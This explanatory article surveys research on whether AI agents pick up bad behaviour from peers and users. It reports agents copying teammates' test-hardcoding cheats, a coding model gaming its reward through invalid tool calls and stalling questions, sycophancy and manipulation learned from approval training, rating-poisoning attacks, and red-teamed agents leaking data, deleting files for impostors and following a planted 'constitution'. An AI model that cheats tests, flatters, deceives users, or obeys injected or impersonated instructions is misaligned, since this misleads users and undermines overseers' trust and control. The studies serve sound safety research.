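# Can AI agents learn undesirable behaviour from other agents and from humans during interaction?

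## What does it mean for an AI agent to learn from an interaction?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It opens files, runs programs, searches the web and sends messages, and after each result it chooses the next step. Much of the text it reads comes from the person who set the task, strangers whose web pages it opens and, increasingly, other agents working in the same environment. Some of that text shows cheating, gives harmful instructions or argues for something false. Researchers ask whether an agent that would have behaved well on its own picks up such behaviour from what it reads, and whether the change lasts after the conversation ends.

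"Learning" can mean several things for an AI agent, which differ in how long the behaviour lasts. An agent that picks up a bad habit during a session may lose it when the session ends. It may also write the habit into a file that it reads in later sessions, or its developer may train the model on the session, in which case the habit can appear in every later copy of the model. A finding about a single conversation is therefore poor evidence about later sessions. The remedies also differ, since deleting a note is much easier than retraining a model.

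In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) criticised developers for building and testing AI systems in isolation when those systems will soon interact with one another. They divided group failures into miscoordination (agents with a shared goal fail to work together), conflict, and collusion (agents cooperate when nobody wants them to), and listed seven underlying risk factors, two of which bear on learning. "Selection pressures" are the ways that training, and people's choices about which models to keep, favour some dispositions over others; a model that learns from human text and feedback can also take on human biases. "Network effects" arise as agents pass facts, instructions and goals to one another. In a small demonstration that involved no malicious agents, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100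 news articles in different styles and answered ten factual questions about each article after every rewrite. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

Large groups of agents were still rare at that point, but by August 2026 Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* described real cases. In one, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face and cited their peers' participation in their written reasoning as a reason to continue.

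### How an agent runs

An AI agent consists of a model and an ordinary program that runs around it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training sets and ordinary use does not change. Given a stretch of text, the model produces a continuation. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the surrounding program for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This can repeat hundreds of times before the user gets an answer.

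The model keeps nothing between queries. Codex resends the entire conversation each time, with the old prompt as the exact beginning of the new one. When an agent appears to remember a file it opened ten minutes ago, the model is processing that file's text again.

An agent's context is a single running sequence of text that contains instructions, messages, files and the agent's own earlier steps. Items in the sequence are labelled. For example, Codex's prompt marks each message with a role, and the model is supposed to give the developer's messages more weight than the user's. But a label is only more text for the model to take into account, and a stranger's file ends up in the same sequence as the user's instructions.

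The context also has a maximum length. When a long session nears it, the program replaces the conversation with a summary, a step engineers call compaction. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, the company's coding agent Claude Code keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and drops redundant tool output. Such a summary could easily keep a decision but omit the file that prompted it.

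### One shortcut in three places

Suppose a coding agent has to write a function that reports whether a year is a leap year, and five automatic tests will check it. Four of the tests are right, but the fifth expects 1900 to be a leap year, which it was not under the Gregorian rule, so no honest solution can pass all five. (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave real agents this and similar tasks in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*) The rules forbid tampering with the tests or writing code to suit them. However, the shared folder contains another agent's finished work, which includes a line that answers "yes" for 1900 alone.

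When the agent opens the colleague's file, the contents are added to its **context**, the text the model is given to work from. Before that, the agent might have reported the broken test and stopped. Now its context includes an example of another way to deal with the test, and the agent writes the same line.

This is in-context learning: the model infers a pattern from examples in its context and continues it. The effect became widely known with GPT-3 in 2020. A user who types three English words with their French translations, and then a fourth English word, will get French back, though nobody has retrained anything. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts it in a formula:

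y ∼ p(y | P, x; θ)

Here x is the new question, P is the examples in the prompt, θ is the weights, and y is the output, which the model draws from a probability distribution that depends on x, P and θ. Adding examples changes P but not θ. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes a slow outer loop, in which training adjusts the weights over many tasks, and a fast inner loop, in which the trained model adapts to the examples it is given.

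The formula does not require a helpful user to choose the examples, as one does in the textbook case. A colleague's use of a forbidden shortcut is also an example, and only experiments can show how strongly it influences the agent. Once the session ends, P is empty again, and the same agent would face the same broken test as if for the first time.

An agent can retain information between sessions through **persistent memory**, which consists of files that it writes in one session and reads in a later one. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, each session starts with a fresh context. The program then loads instruction files that people have written for the project and the beginning of an index to the agent's own notes (up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes). Those notes can include corrections from the user and approaches that the user has confirmed.

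Suppose the agent writes in its notes: "Test 5 in these suites is often wrong. Return the expected value directly." The next week, when it has a different function to write, the note is in its context from the start, without any sign of the colleague, and looks like advice from experience. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes until the user or the agent edits them, so a note can outlast the record of where it came from. Other sessions can also read the note, because sessions on one machine that work on the same code repository share a notes folder. If the note gets into the project's instruction file, it reaches the whole team. The shortcut itself also stays in the repository, where the next agent to open the file finds it, as this one did.

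None of this changes the model. A note influences the agent only because the program puts it back into P, so deleting the note removes its influence on sessions that start afterwards.

The **weights** change only if somebody trains the model, for example when the developer uses transcripts of such sessions to improve the next version. One common method is reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task, some procedure scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the steps behind high scores more probable and the steps behind low scores less probable. The score can come from automatic tests or from people. When it comes from people, raters usually compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and its prediction serves as the score. Either way, the score alone determines whether the algorithm makes the steps in an attempt more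 or less probable. The leap-year transcript has five passes out of five, so unless someone filters it out or the scoring detects the trick, training will make the trick more likely. Because this change is in θ, it will persist in sessions with no colleague, no notes and an empty context. Training the model to imitate successful transcripts, without using scores, will have much the same result.

Some developers already train their models on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into scores, uses them to adjust the model's weights, and ships a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor's system at first discarded any attempt that contained an invalid tool request, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let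 it avoid a bad score. This is reward hacking, earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Composer learned this behaviour through its interactions with users, but did not copy it from any of them.

In another small experiment by Hammond and colleagues, a model came closer to picking up a behaviour. They trained a Llama 2 model on 120 invented documents that mentioned how certain phrases can hijack a language model, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as high as possible. When the model was led to expect that another language model would do the scoring, it tried such a hijack in 4% of cases. It never did so with a human scorer. However, the reported comparison is between scorers, so it doesn't show what the same model would have done without the documents.

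### Four routes to the same line of code

An inspector who finds the forbidden line in the work of two agents cannot tell from the line how it got there.

The colleague's file might have contained a comment telling any AI that opened it to hardcode the answers to failing tests, and the agent might have obeyed. This would be prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it, to get the agent to follow instructions that don't come from its user. The agent could cheat in this case without having seen anyone else do so.

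Or there was no order at all, only working code, and the agent copied what worked.

An agent may also be persuaded by a colleague's claim, for example that broken tests do not count and everyone hardcodes answers to them. Experimenters can test for this without settling whether language models have beliefs. They can check whether the agent gives the claim in its own words as a reason, or acts on it where the original message offered no example. Ozer and colleagues looked for the justification after a scripted teammate announced that it had hardcoded its answer and added, "Everyone does it with these broken suites." Among agents that then cheated, 13.7% defended the act as normal practice, compared with 3.4% of cheating agents whose teammate had stayed silent. One told its user that it was following "the team's established practice". The excuse did spread, though most of the agents that cheated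 never used it. Because the message included the deed, the method and the excuse together, the experiment does not show which of them led agents to change their behaviour.

The remaining possibility is that neither agent read the other's work, and both took the same shortcut because they ran on the same model and met the same broken test. Hammond and colleagues expected this to happen often, since only a few companies can afford to build the leading models, and agents that share a model share its weaknesses. In Ozer and colleagues' study, 155 of 180 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had code that passed the faulty test on their first run, before the teammate had posted anything. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a third of the agents in teams cheated in the opening round, when the record of their teammates' work was still empty.

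Obeying, copying and being persuaded are all forms of transmission, because something passes from one party to another. Agents merely failing in the same way is not transmission, even if it looks like an outbreak. Shared environments can be harder to classify. Anderson points out that a feature of such an environment, such as a popular website, could make many agents misbehave at once. If the website contains someone's instructions or example, and the agents follow it, each has learned from the website, though not from the other agents. If the agents all fail because of the same faulty test, nothing has been transmitted, since the test doesn't contain anyone's behaviour.

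It can be impossible to tell from records alone whether agents learned a behaviour from each other or arrived at it separately. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, considered reports that OpenAI agents working on different tasks had converged on the same message board. A hidden channel between the agents, common inputs and independent discovery would each explain the convergence equally well.

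### The same agent, with and without exposure

Testing whether agents learn a behaviour from an interaction requires comparing two groups with the same model, task and rules. One group reads the bad example, instruction or argument (exposure) and the other does not. The test is whether more of the exposed agents act on it (adoption). The experimenter has to decide which agents read it, because agents can choose their company. Criminologists have struggled with the same problem for decades, since delinquents have delinquent friends partly by choosing them. Anderson notes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident would probably not have found their message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so comparing agents that read it with agents that did not would overstate how much the board corrupted them.

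Ozer and colleagues' experiment is a good example of the test. They ran 420 teams, each with three agents on the same model and a fourth member that the researchers controlled. In a third of the teams the fourth member admitted to cheating, in a third it said that it had left the faulty test failing and reported the problem, and in a third it was present but silent. Tasks, instructions and pressure were the same for all teams. The silent member matters because, if those teams had had no fourth member, the researchers couldn't have separated the effect of the message from the effect of having another teammate.

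Across all seven models, the confession raised the cheating rate only from 62.9% to 66.2%, but the effect varied widely between models. Among agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the rate rose from 78.3% to 98.3%. The two Claude models never cheated under any condition, although more than nine in ten of their agents read the teammate's message. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated every time, even with a silent teammate, and none of its agents opened the message. Anyone who saw only the teams with a cheating teammate could have mistaken this for total contagion.

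Exposure also has to come before the decision it might influence. In a pilot run, 36 agents never read the message because the notice of it arrived after they had decided to submit their work, and the researchers had to change the timing. If the researchers hadn't checked whether the agents read the message, they might have concluded that the agents read it and ignored it.

The same comparison can show whether the effect of an interaction persists in memory or in the weights. To test memory, an experimenter starts some fresh sessions with the exposed agent's notes and others without them. To test the weights, the experimenter trains one copy of a model on transcripts that contain the shortcut and another copy on clean transcripts, then starts both from an empty context. A difference that appears only within the original conversation is evidence only for an effect of context.

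Contagion in the strict sense also requires the agent that adopted the behaviour to expose others to it. Wu and colleagues treat these steps separately, which is useful because an agent may rarely invent a bad strategy yet readily follow one it receives as established work, and the number of others it then affects is a separate quantity. Ozer and colleagues wanted to measure that last step among their real agents, but only 60 of the 1,260 posted anything in the team chat, and the study found no clear evidence that those posts led other agents to cheat.

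## What can agents pick up from the people they deal with?

The best-known case of people teaching a chatbot to misbehave is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Tay posted in the style of a 19-year-old American girl and learned from the users who wrote to it. Some of them sent it racist and sexist messages, and it soon began posting its own. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people".

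Many of Tay's worst posts came from users telling it to "repeat after me", and echoing a sentence on command involves no learning. Other posts were not simple repetition. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up" without being told to repeat anything. That answer may have come from the day's conversations or from the text Microsoft built Tay on, and there was no copy of Tay kept away from the trolls to compare it with. The closest comparison is Xiaoice, a related Microsoft chatbot in China, which had held more than 40 million conversations apparently without a major incident. This suggests that Tay's users mattered, though the two chatbots differed in language and audience, and perhaps in much else.

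Current language models usually can't go wrong in this way, because their weights stay fixed while they talk to people. Users can still change a model's behaviour more slowly by rating its replies, because the developer trains the next version on those ratings.

### Training on approval

ChatGPT users can rate a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down. OpenAI can use these ratings in a later round of reinforcement learning, but a rating doesn't change the model by itself. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores each reply on several signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. It decides how much each signal counts and uses the combined score as the reward.

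People press thumbs up for many reasons, such as an answer being right, being friendly or agreeing with them, and the click doesn't record which. If agreeable replies get slightly more clicks than accurate but unwelcome ones, training on clicks will push the model towards agreement, even for users who never clicked anything. Researchers call the result sycophancy. It differs from copying because the model learns what its users reward, which may be something they never do themselves.

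In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o for this reason. It finished rolling out the update on April 25 in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the affair. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday, April 27. That night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

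OpenAI's explanation is tentative. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks had probably amplified the shift. It didn't report training a version without the clicks, so outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who thought that "including thumbs up data at all is risky".

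OpenAI's checks before release had missed the problem. The model did well in automatic tests and in a trial with a small number of users. But the company judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so a model that had learned to win thumbs-up clicks was likely to pass. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the good results from the automatic tests and the trial. It said afterwards that it would add a sycophancy test and let behaviour problems of this kind block a launch.

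### From flattery to manipulation

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation that user approval can teach a model worse things than flattery. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta. It talked to users simulated by other language models, which also gave the thumbs up or down. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with the new version.

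The training method was KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which works directly on clicks. In its simplest form it minimises the average of

loss = 1 − σ( f · β · (r − z₀) ), where r = log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the reply, and f is the click, +1 for thumbs up and −1 for thumbs down. The fraction compares the model's current probability of giving the reply with that of a reference copy, so r is positive if training has made the reply more likely. The term z₀ measures how far the model has drifted from the copy overall, β sets how sharply the loss responds, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. To reduce the loss, the algorithm has to raise r for replies users liked and lower it for replies they disliked, whether or not the replies are true.

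The simulated users' conversations covered four kinds of situation, with about 128,000 different openings in all. Some users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as drugs, violence or theft, and wanted its approval. Some wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. Others asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, or asked political questions that revealed their own views. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage the temptation, claim that the failed booking had gone through, leave out the risks of the harmful act, and agree with even the most extreme political views.

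At first every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic in settings like therapy. For the therapy setting, the researchers therefore made most users reward sound advice and only a few reward encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from cues in what it read about them. It encouraged those users and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Training favours this split because a model that treats all users alike loses approval from one of the groups. The split also makes the harm hard to find, since a random sample of conversations would look almost entirely fine.

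Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety data into each round of training, up to three quarters of the total, which did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, though, the filter stopped the lies but the model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

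All of these results come from simulated users whom the researchers had set up to reward bad behaviour. In the setting about first-time temptations, users who gave in were designed to have a good experience, which the researchers call unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what approval training can do if some users give such feedback, but they do not show how many real users do. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights also became more harmful, so the effect was not limited to one small model.

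A model can learn to mislead even from an audience that isn't gullible. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played all 20, using different personas. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

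The table gives the share of messages in which another model, GPT-4o, found each problem before and after training with text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Populist rhetoric in election statements | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Disinformation in election statements | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
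| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, and one fell. The figure people usually remember from the paper, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, was an increase from 1.66% to 4.79%. Most of the other changes are small, but they arose as a by-product, from an audience that never asked for falsehoods. For example, the description of one watch case didn't mention its material, but after training, the model's pitch called it silicone. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales text to the original in 520 of 925 comparisons.

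The main weakness is that El and Zou compared each model before and after training, which doesn't separate the effect of the audience's taste from the effect of the model training on its own writing. A copy trained on the losing pitches would have helped to tell the two apart.

### Hostile raters, and honest ones

The raters described so far weren't trying to corrupt the model, but in *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) examined what one malicious user could do with only prompts and the rating buttons. The user can't write the replies used for training, but can prompt the model so that it sometimes states a falsehood, then upvote the falsehood whenever it appears. If the developer later trains on those ratings, the model becomes more likely to state the falsehood to all users.

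The researchers tried this on open models with about 7 billion weights. In one test, a tenth of 2,000 rated replies were used to promote an animal that doesn't exist. The model picked the false description over the true answer 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a test of general ability stayed about the same.

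In these experiments, the number of bad ratings mattered more than their share, so a large majority of honest users did not cancel out a few hostile ones. In the test with false financial news, 100 bad ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones were enough for the model to pick the false answer 73% of the time, compared with 34% when there were no bad ratings. Hillel and colleagues suspect that the bad ratings all shift the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and do little to counteract this.

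Those figures come from tests in which the model had to choose between two answers, and the attack was much weaker when the researchers asked open questions. For the invented animal and the false news, the model mostly wrote what it would have written without the attack. Even in a preliminary run where half of 10,000 ratings were hostile, the falsehood appeared in only 16% of answers. After the ordinary attack, however, the model wrote a known security flaw into 60% of its programs. The researchers think it already knew how to write insecure code and only had to come to prefer it. The attack also had a smaller effect under Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), another common method, which trains on pairs of replies. Commercial developers may have safeguards that outsiders can't test.

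Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose a defence for DPO. They suppose that an attacker has reversed up to K of the N comparisons in a dataset, so that the worse reply looks like the preferred one, and that the developer doesn't know which. For a simple class of models, the damage that a reversal can do to each training step has a fixed size, which the developer can calculate in advance:

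s = β ‖ψ(x, y₁) − ψ(x, y₂)‖

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two replies, and the function ψ turns a prompt and a reply into a list of numbers that describe them. The bars measure the distance between the two descriptions. The more the replies differ, the larger s is and the more damage a reversal does. The defence drops the K comparisons with the largest s, whether or not they were reversed, and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight.

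An attacker can then exploit only the comparisons that matter less. This has a drawback even when there is no attack, because dropping honest ratings also changes the model, by an amount that can grow with K/N. The developer also has to guess K. Yang and colleagues proved their guarantees for models far simpler than a language model, and have only preliminary results for models outside that simpler class.

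Honest ratings can still mislead a model. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) examines how much influence someone gains by choosing who rates which item. Suppose Alice is quick to call health advice unsafe and Bob is quick to call political answers unsafe. An organiser who gives Alice the health advice and Bob the political answers will collect more "unsafe" verdicts than one who does the reverse, though both raters are honest and do the same amount of work. In a simulation with real safety ratings from 104 people, this kind of assignment raised the share of new replies that a trained model flagged as unsafe from about 16% to 72%. On another split of the same data, the share rose only from 0% to 5%, so the size of the effect is hard to predict. In a separate test with videos of road hazards, fixing some assignments in advance by a rule that ignored past ratings reduced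 the organiser's influence but did not remove it.

Some ratings may not express a settled opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. So even without an attacker, a developer who wants a model to learn from people has to decide which people, and which of their answers, it should learn from.

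### Agents that train on daily use

Developers usually gather feedback, train a new version of an agent and release it some time later. During 2026 researchers have been trying to shorten that delay. *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that agents receive feedback all the time while they work, and that a developer who ignores it gives up performance indefinitely. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) applies this idea to personal agents. The system treats whatever follows an agent's action as feedback, including a user's correction or repeated question. It extracts a judgement of the action and a hint about what to do differently, and trains the model in the background while the agent keeps working.

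Other systems train the agent while the user is away. In *Sleep-Time Training* (2026), an auxiliary model turns the day's attempts, most of which failed, into demonstrations that the system has verified in the environment. It also finds and repairs the earliest faulty steps, so the agent can train on the difference between the original and repaired attempts. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) treats the agent's weights and stored notes as a single state that can change after every task, based on one live attempt and one piece of feedback.

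These methods aim to make agents better at their tasks, and *Sleep-Time Training* reports clear gains. But the methods could also make an agent more dependent on a few people. In a shared model, other users' ratings can offset a bad one, though Hillel and colleagues found this effect weaker than expected. When a personal agent trains on one person's reactions, nobody else's feedback can correct that person's mistakes. Checking demonstrations against the environment should help with tasks that have a definite outcome, such as running a program, but it can't show whether advice was good for the user.

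Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on live use, and Composer learned two undesirable ways to avoid bad scores. It made broken tool requests, and it put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that Composer was editing less, and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that tricks like this are harder to get away with in live training, because a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users trying to get work done will complain. The argument is good when users can see the failure, as a programmer soon does when no code arrives. It is weaker for the booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained, whose users couldn't see the error, and for GPT-4o, whose trial users liked the sycophantic version. Cursor also measures whether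 Composer's edits stay in the user's code, which is harder to influence through flattery than a thumbs-up rating. Live training improved that measure by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

### Twenty researchers and six agents

People can also make an agent misbehave when nobody is training it. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes what happened when twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make six live agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to email, chat, files and a persistent memory. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, but other people could write to it by email or on a shared chat server, and it could rewrite its own instruction files. OpenClaw's security guidance warns against giving strangers this kind of access, so these agents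 were easier targets than carefully configured ones would be.

Most of the successful attacks came from researchers who didn't own the agent and kept pressing it. One emailed a secret to an agent called Ash and then asked it to delete the email, which it had no tool to do. After more pressure and two confirmations from the researcher, Ash wiped its own mail setup and reported success, but the email was still on the provider's server. Another researcher blamed Ash for a technical fault, said time was running out, and obtained a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Ash then gave him the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give out a Social Security number from an email but disclosed it when the researcher asked for the whole email.

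Appeals to guilt also worked on Ash, which had published the names of six researchers without asking them. One of them said that this violated his privacy, and he rejected each remedy Ash offered as too little. Ash removed names from its memory, showed him what it had removed, agreed to leave the server, and then refused to help other people who wrote to it. But it would not delete its entire memory file, and it stayed on the server when its owner told it to.

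In the most damaging of these attacks, a researcher changed their display name to that of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash compared account numbers and refused. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of that exchange, so it lost its earlier suspicion and accepted the name. It then deleted its memory and configuration files on request and gave the researcher administrative access.

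In nearly all of these cases the agent was obeying a request, which needn't leave a lasting habit, even when the result, such as a deleted file, is permanent. One attack, however, gave Ash a lasting source of bad instructions. A researcher proposed that they write a "constitution" for the chat server together. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit it. The researcher later added "holidays" on which Ash was to behave in particular ways, for example by trying to get other agents to shut down. When the researcher reminded Ash to read the constitution and act on it, Ash refused about half the time. After the researcher reworded the instructions, Ash eventually complied in every case. It sent manipulative emails to another agent and removed people on a list of "banned members" from the server.

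Ash also sent the link to Jarvis and explained what the document was for, though the constitution contained no instruction to do so and no person had told Ash to. The study doesn't report that Jarvis then followed the constitution, so it shows that a second agent was exposed to the document but not that it adopted the behaviour. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) reports that routine conversations can also gradually distort an agent's stored notes, even with no attacker involved.

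The agents resisted other attempts. Ash would not forge the sender's address on an email, and Jarvis would not alter email records directly, despite repeated arguments from the researchers. Doug and Mira, the two agents running on Claude, both rejected an email from a man who claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over his accounts. But they checked his story by asking the chat account that he said was stolen. Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures and didn't record every attempt that failed, so their cases show what can happen but not how often.

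Agents can also pass on good advice, as Doug did to Mira. A researcher had asked both of them to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When their owner reminded them to deal with their email, each posted a summary of its work in a shared channel, and Doug warned Mira that the file request looked like social engineering. Mira announced a "lesson learned" and said it would stop complying. The researchers later searched Mira's memory files but could not find the lesson.

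## Do agents copy misconduct they see in other agents' work?

Agents that work together mostly learn about each other from the work itself, rather than from messages like Doug's warning to Mira. A coding agent has to open a colleague's file to build on it, and if the colleague cheated, the file contains the cheat. In 2026 several research groups tested whether reading such work makes an agent cheat too. The largest test, by Vaid, was a series of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Vaid fixed the design, the analysis and a predicted result for each experiment before running it.

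### A faulty test and a shared record

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, like the leap-year task. The problems came from ImpossibleBench, a public collection. The instructions told agents not to change or bypass the tests and not to write code tailored to particular test inputs. An agent that couldn't finish the task as specified was told to write "ABORT" and explain why. An honest agent could do that or submit correct code that failed the faulty test, while a cheating agent made the faulty test pass.

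Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most versions, an automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so cheats were labelled "accepted" and correct solutions "rejected".

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 for three rounds. Among agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. All of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model used for about four fifths of the agents in the series.

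The gap between 94% and 4% may overstate the effect of reading a cheat, because the experiment didn't control which teams had one in their record. If agents are more likely to cheat on some problems than others, teams working on those problems will cheat more in both rounds, even if no agent reads the record. Later experiments avoided this by fixing what each agent's record contained. The table shows the share of agents that cheated in one of these experiments.

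| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The first cheat that agents saw accounted for most of the increase in cheating. Across ten comparisons, the odds of cheating were 119 times as high for agents that could see a teammate's accepted cheat as for agents that worked alone or had an empty record (95% confidence interval 72 to 197). The effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two small open models. It did not appear in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

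The agents copied the idea of cheating from other agents more than the text of the cheats. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code. Agents also copied cheats more often when another agent had written them (48 of 84 cases) than when the experimenters had (11 of 84). Studies that rely on hand-written bad examples may therefore underestimate how much agents copy.

### Permission or method

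Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may treat an accepted label as permission, because it shows what the system tolerates in practice, whatever the instructions forbid. Or the record may simply give working code to agents that have found no honest way past the faulty test. Changing the label on the same code should remove most of its influence if the first explanation is right, but should have little effect if the second is.

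Each prediction was partly right. When agents saw identical code, the odds that they copied a cheat were 22 times as high if it was labelled accepted as if it was unlabelled, rejected, or accepted and later reversed. In one experiment, adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author cut copying from 96% to 68%. But 68% is still far above the 7% of agents that cheated when working alone, and most agents also copied a cheat with a plain "rejected" label, so permission can't explain all of the copying.

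Better code review didn't solve the problem either. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read and labelled each submission, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the cheat's code stayed in the agents' records, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that could then read it cheated anyway.

Permission can also lead agents to cheat when they have seen no example of cheating. When lone agents with an empty record were told in one extra sentence that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team members with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. The live teams had this sentence in their instructions, which helps explain why a third of their agents cheated in the opening round. It probably also explains Luna's high starting rate in the table, since 30 of 68 is 44%.

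Agents were no more likely to cheat when the cheat's author recommended the approach in the team chat (53 of 84) than when the author stayed silent (54 of 84). Agents that copied an accepted cheat often gave the acceptance as their reason, and one wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". But a model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its behaviour, so the label experiments are better evidence than these remarks.

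Vaid also used a probe, a simple detector trained on a model's internal activity, to look for signs that Llama-3.1-8B registered cheating as permitted. On a scale where 0 is the reading when the model works alone and 1 is the reading when it has been told that cheating is allowed, the reading was 0.49 when the model saw a colleague's cheat labelled as accepted and 0.35 when it saw the same cheat without labels. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the label itself has an effect. The unlabelled reading does suggest that a colleague's cheat registers in the model somewhat like permission, even when nobody has approved it.

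Two results fit neither explanation well. Seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test raised cheating from 0% to 14%, although there was no cheat to copy and no approval. Agents also copied less when the record included a note that the test was wrong. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 86% to 44%, Terra's from 61% to 32%, and Luna's only from 95% to 81%. If agents had copied the cheat purely to get round a test they already knew was wrong, the note should have made no difference. Some of them may have taken the accepted code as a sign that the test's odd expected value was correct.

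The simplest interpretation is that seeing a working example of cheating is enough to make many agents cheat, and that many more do so when the cheating is accepted.

### Hearing about a violation

Evidence from outside programming suggests that hearing about others' misconduct has a weaker effect when there is no method to copy. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models play a company's purchasing assistant. The instructions included an environmental regulation requiring certified suppliers for large purchases, but certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. Breaking the rule took no skill, since the assistant only had to recommend the cheaper supplier.

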